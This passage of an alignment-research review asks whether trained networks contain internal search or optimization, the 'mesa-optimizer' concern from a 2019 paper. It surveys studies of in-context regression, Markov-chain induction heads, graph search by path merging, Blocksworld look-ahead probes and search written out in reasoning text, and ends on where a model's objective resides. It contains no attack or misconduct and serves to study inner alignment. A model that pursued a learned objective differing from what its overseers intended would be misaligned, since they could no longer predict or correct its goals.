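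Another participant in that discussion suggested this optimizer is easy to learn because attention is already close to a step of gradient descent. Someone else added that if one step reduces the error, training will reinforce it even if no other layer does anything similar. Gradient descent on a prompt therefore avoids the reachability problem, in which a partial search doesn't help. Planning may not avoid it, and the participant who pointed to attention thought most other optimization algorithms might still be prohibitively hard to learn.

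### How many tasks it takes to generalize

The 2019 toy model implies that training on more varied tasks should favour a general procedure over separately tuned policies. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to a controlled test of this. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and their weighted sum plus some noise, and the transformer had to predict the sum for each new set of inputs. The researchers varied how many different weight lists appeared in training while holding the total number of prompts constant.

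They compared the transformers with two ideal strategies. The memorizing strategy stores every training task and averages their predictions, giving more influence to tasks that better fit the examples in the prompt. The general strategy is ridge regression, which fits new weights to the examples while keeping the weights small. Memorizing gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so it always scores best on the training objective.

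With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the memorizer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, but until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, additional training moved them back towards memorizing. Above that threshold, additional training on the same tasks brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

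| Change | Number of tasks at which the reversal happens |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 weights per task | Roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 |
| Stronger weight decay | Lower, but performance is worse |
| Small network made wider or deeper | Higher |
| Larger network made wider | No change |

Diversity shifted the results in the direction Hubinger and colleagues predicted. With extra capacity, the small network kept memorizing up to a larger number of tasks, which fits the argument that limited size forces a network to compress its policy.

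Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but its description gets longer with every task it stores. If T is the amount of training, the log odds that a network memorizes instead of generalizing are

γT^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's training error is, and ΔC is the extra penalty for its complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates. The complexity penalty dominates early in training, so the network generalizes. With enough training, the first term overtakes the penalty and the network memorizes. The switch happens when the expression equals zero, at time (ΔC/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple that time.

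This model has three fitted constants, one of them in the complexity penalty, and it predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task very closely without using their weights. This result is some of the best evidence for the compression argument's premise that training favours short descriptions, although Wurgaft and colleagues assume this preference rather than derive it. They estimated description length by compressing code and data with ordinary compression software, and acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. The fitted complexity penalty also fell as networks got wider, so the pressure towards short procedures may be weaker in larger models.

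The two groups disagree about what happens when training runs very long. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, networks only get closer to the general strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift back towards memorizing even with many tasks, though they allow that the drift could take arbitrarily long if the two strategies give nearly the same answers.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) may explain why both patterns occur. In it, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first during training. Above it, the general circuit forms first, but the network can still switch to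 memorizing later. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to reliably store and retrieve the individual chains, so it keeps generalizing however long it trains.

### A general procedure that doesn't search

Raventós and colleagues measured what their transformers predicted but not how the transformers computed those predictions, so none of this yet shows that diversity produces search. The networks may have run something like gradient descent to approximate ridge regression, or they may have used another method that gives the same output.

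Gibson and colleagues examined the mechanism by replacing the information passing along each connection between components with its average value and measuring how much the network's predictions changed. With enough variety in training, the network developed an induction head. Given the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, A, for example, this circuit finds what followed the three earlier A's and predicts B with a probability of about two thirds and C with about one third. The procedure works for Markov chains that never appeared in training, but it only counts, with no candidates to choose between and no objective.

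In this case, diversity favoured a general procedure over memorization, as the 2019 argument implies, but that procedure wasn't an optimizer. The induction head is closer to the general heuristics Shah had in mind. Predicting a Markov chain doesn't require search, so a fair test needs a task where counting and similar shortcuts fail.

### Searching a graph

Finding a route through a graph of one-way links is such a task. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Kim, He and several colleagues trained small transformers on it. Each prompt lists the links of a graph without loops and names a start and a goal, and the transformer has to output the next point on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead the transformer must search to tell the right branch from a wrong one.

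The choice of training graphs made a large difference, even though every network in this comparison trained on 883 million examples. Random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than one or two steps, and a network trained on them did badly on harder graphs. A network trained on graphs that the researchers had built to defeat shortcuts, with every lookahead equally common, was almost perfect. When they left out lookaheads above 12, the network managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Many different examples are therefore not enough if simple rules solve most of them, because N in the toy model can still be small.

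To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and traced which changes affected the answer. The results fit a method they call path merging. The activations for each point in the graph store which other points it can reach, and each layer combines these sets. If point 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, the next layer can record that 1 reaches 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight. The researchers found this pattern when they traced the trained networks, but not when they traced an untrained one.

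Path merging fits the 2019 definition about as well as the Sokoban network's planning does, and raises the same question about the objective. The network processes every point at once instead of proposing routes and scoring them, and its only criterion is whether a branch leads to the goal. But it works for any goal in the graph, so the method is separate from the target. Unlike the Sokoban network, this one never acted in an environment or received a reward. Training it to predict the next point was enough to produce a planning algorithm, provided that the training data made one necessary.

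### Whether a larger network searches better

Saparov, Kim and He then tested how graph size and network size affect learning. They first kept the network at eight layers and trained 14 copies, each from different random weights, for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the task fell almost to zero. They then kept the graphs at 31 points and made the networks larger. The larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no clear advantage in getting from there to a full solution.

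Small networks can represent the algorithm, since some of them learned it, so the difficulty seems to be that training often fails to find it. The researchers found that adding parameters didn't help in the range they tested, but they allow that much larger networks might behave differently. These experiments don't support Hubinger's suggestion that a big network might contain something close to a search before training begins, though they don't refute it for networks of the size that companies train.

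Depth also matters because each layer extends how far a search can reach within one pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't imply that training will find them. It still supports Hubinger's view that the number of sequential steps matters more than total computation. It also weakens the objection that a network without loops has no room for search, at least for problems like graph search, where a network can work on many parts of a route in parallel.

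### Look-ahead in language models

Researchers have used a stacking puzzle called Blocksworld to test language models for look-ahead. In the puzzle, a player moves coloured blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. Neither was very good at the puzzle, so the researchers first trained both on examples of optimal plans. The models then completed 61% and 63% of the hardest puzzles, which had six blocks and took six steps.

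The researchers then chose 400 puzzles that the models had solved and trained probes to read the remaining moves from the activations at each step. The probes could recover some moves before the models had written them, mainly from the middle and upper layers, but were less accurate for moves further ahead. The models therefore seem to carry information about a few upcoming steps, in a task that is only six steps long.

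That is much weaker than the evidence for planning in the Sokoban network. Each test puzzle had a single optimal solution, so there was no second plan for the probes to detect, and the study doesn't test whether the models compare alternatives. The probes also can't show that the models use this information to choose a move. Men and colleagues did block information from earlier steps, but this tests whether the models depend on past steps, not whether they depend on planned future ones.

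At every step, the attention layers drew heavily on the part of the prompt that described the target arrangement. The goal enters the computation there, but it isn't a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense, because it came from the user and nobody identified a component that scored possible moves against it. Training on optimal plans is also a rather direct way to teach look-ahead, much as training on tree searches was for Leela. We can't infer from these results how common such planning is in models that only learned to predict ordinary text, or in the far more capable models of 2026.

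### Search written out as text

Models that reason at length before answering can try an idea, reject it and return to an earlier point, which is a search in the everyday sense. Whether this search makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how one reads the word "internally" in the 2019 definition.

Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. Suppose that A leads to B and C, B leads only to D, C leads to E, and the goal is E. A model that writes out the search produces A, B, D, B, A, C, E. At each step, it only has to move to an unvisited point that the current point leads to, or go back if there is none. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough to carry out this rule efficiently. The model performs the search over the whole sequence of passes through the network, not within any single pass.

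The 2019 paper identifies a mesa-optimizer with the whole trained model, so the more natural reading is that a model trained to search in text does implement a search. This search could be called external because its intermediate results are in the text, while the Sokoban network's search counts as internal because its results stay in its activations. But both searches are spread over many passes, and the learned weights determine every step. The case is different if a hand-written program generates several answers and selects the best.

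However, writing out steps doesn't always move the search into the text. A model that writes only the correct path still has to choose the right branch before each step, which requires look-ahead within a forward pass. It can do this search in the text only if it is free to take wrong turns and backtrack.

Writing out the steps doesn't make search easy to learn either. When Saparov, Kim and He trained transformers to continue a written depth-first search, three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient-based training can teach a two-layer transformer to perform depth-first search on new graphs. Their proof assumes carefully constructed training data and a simplified version of training, so it doesn't show that ordinary training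 will produce the algorithm.

The text also serves as the model's memory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour search. Unlike a recurrent network, an ordinary transformer can recompute all its earlier activations from the text so far, so the text completely determines the state of the search. However, a person reading the text may not be able to see everything the activations represent.

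Written reasoning makes some experiments much easier than they are on the Sokoban network. Researchers can delete a rejected option from the text, or add a false record that the model has already visited some point, and see whether the model continues as a search would. If removing every alternative from the text leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably selected the answer outside the written reasoning.

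Locating the objective is still a problem. In the graph task, the goal is written in the prompt, where anyone can replace it. The critic who withdrew the argument about difficulty pointed out that a language model can list several ideas in words, rank them and pick the best, but that whether it pursues a goal at all depends on its weights. A model may refuse a goal in its prompt because of its training. Researchers could therefore understand the written search completely and still have to look in the weights for whatever determines which goals the model adopts.
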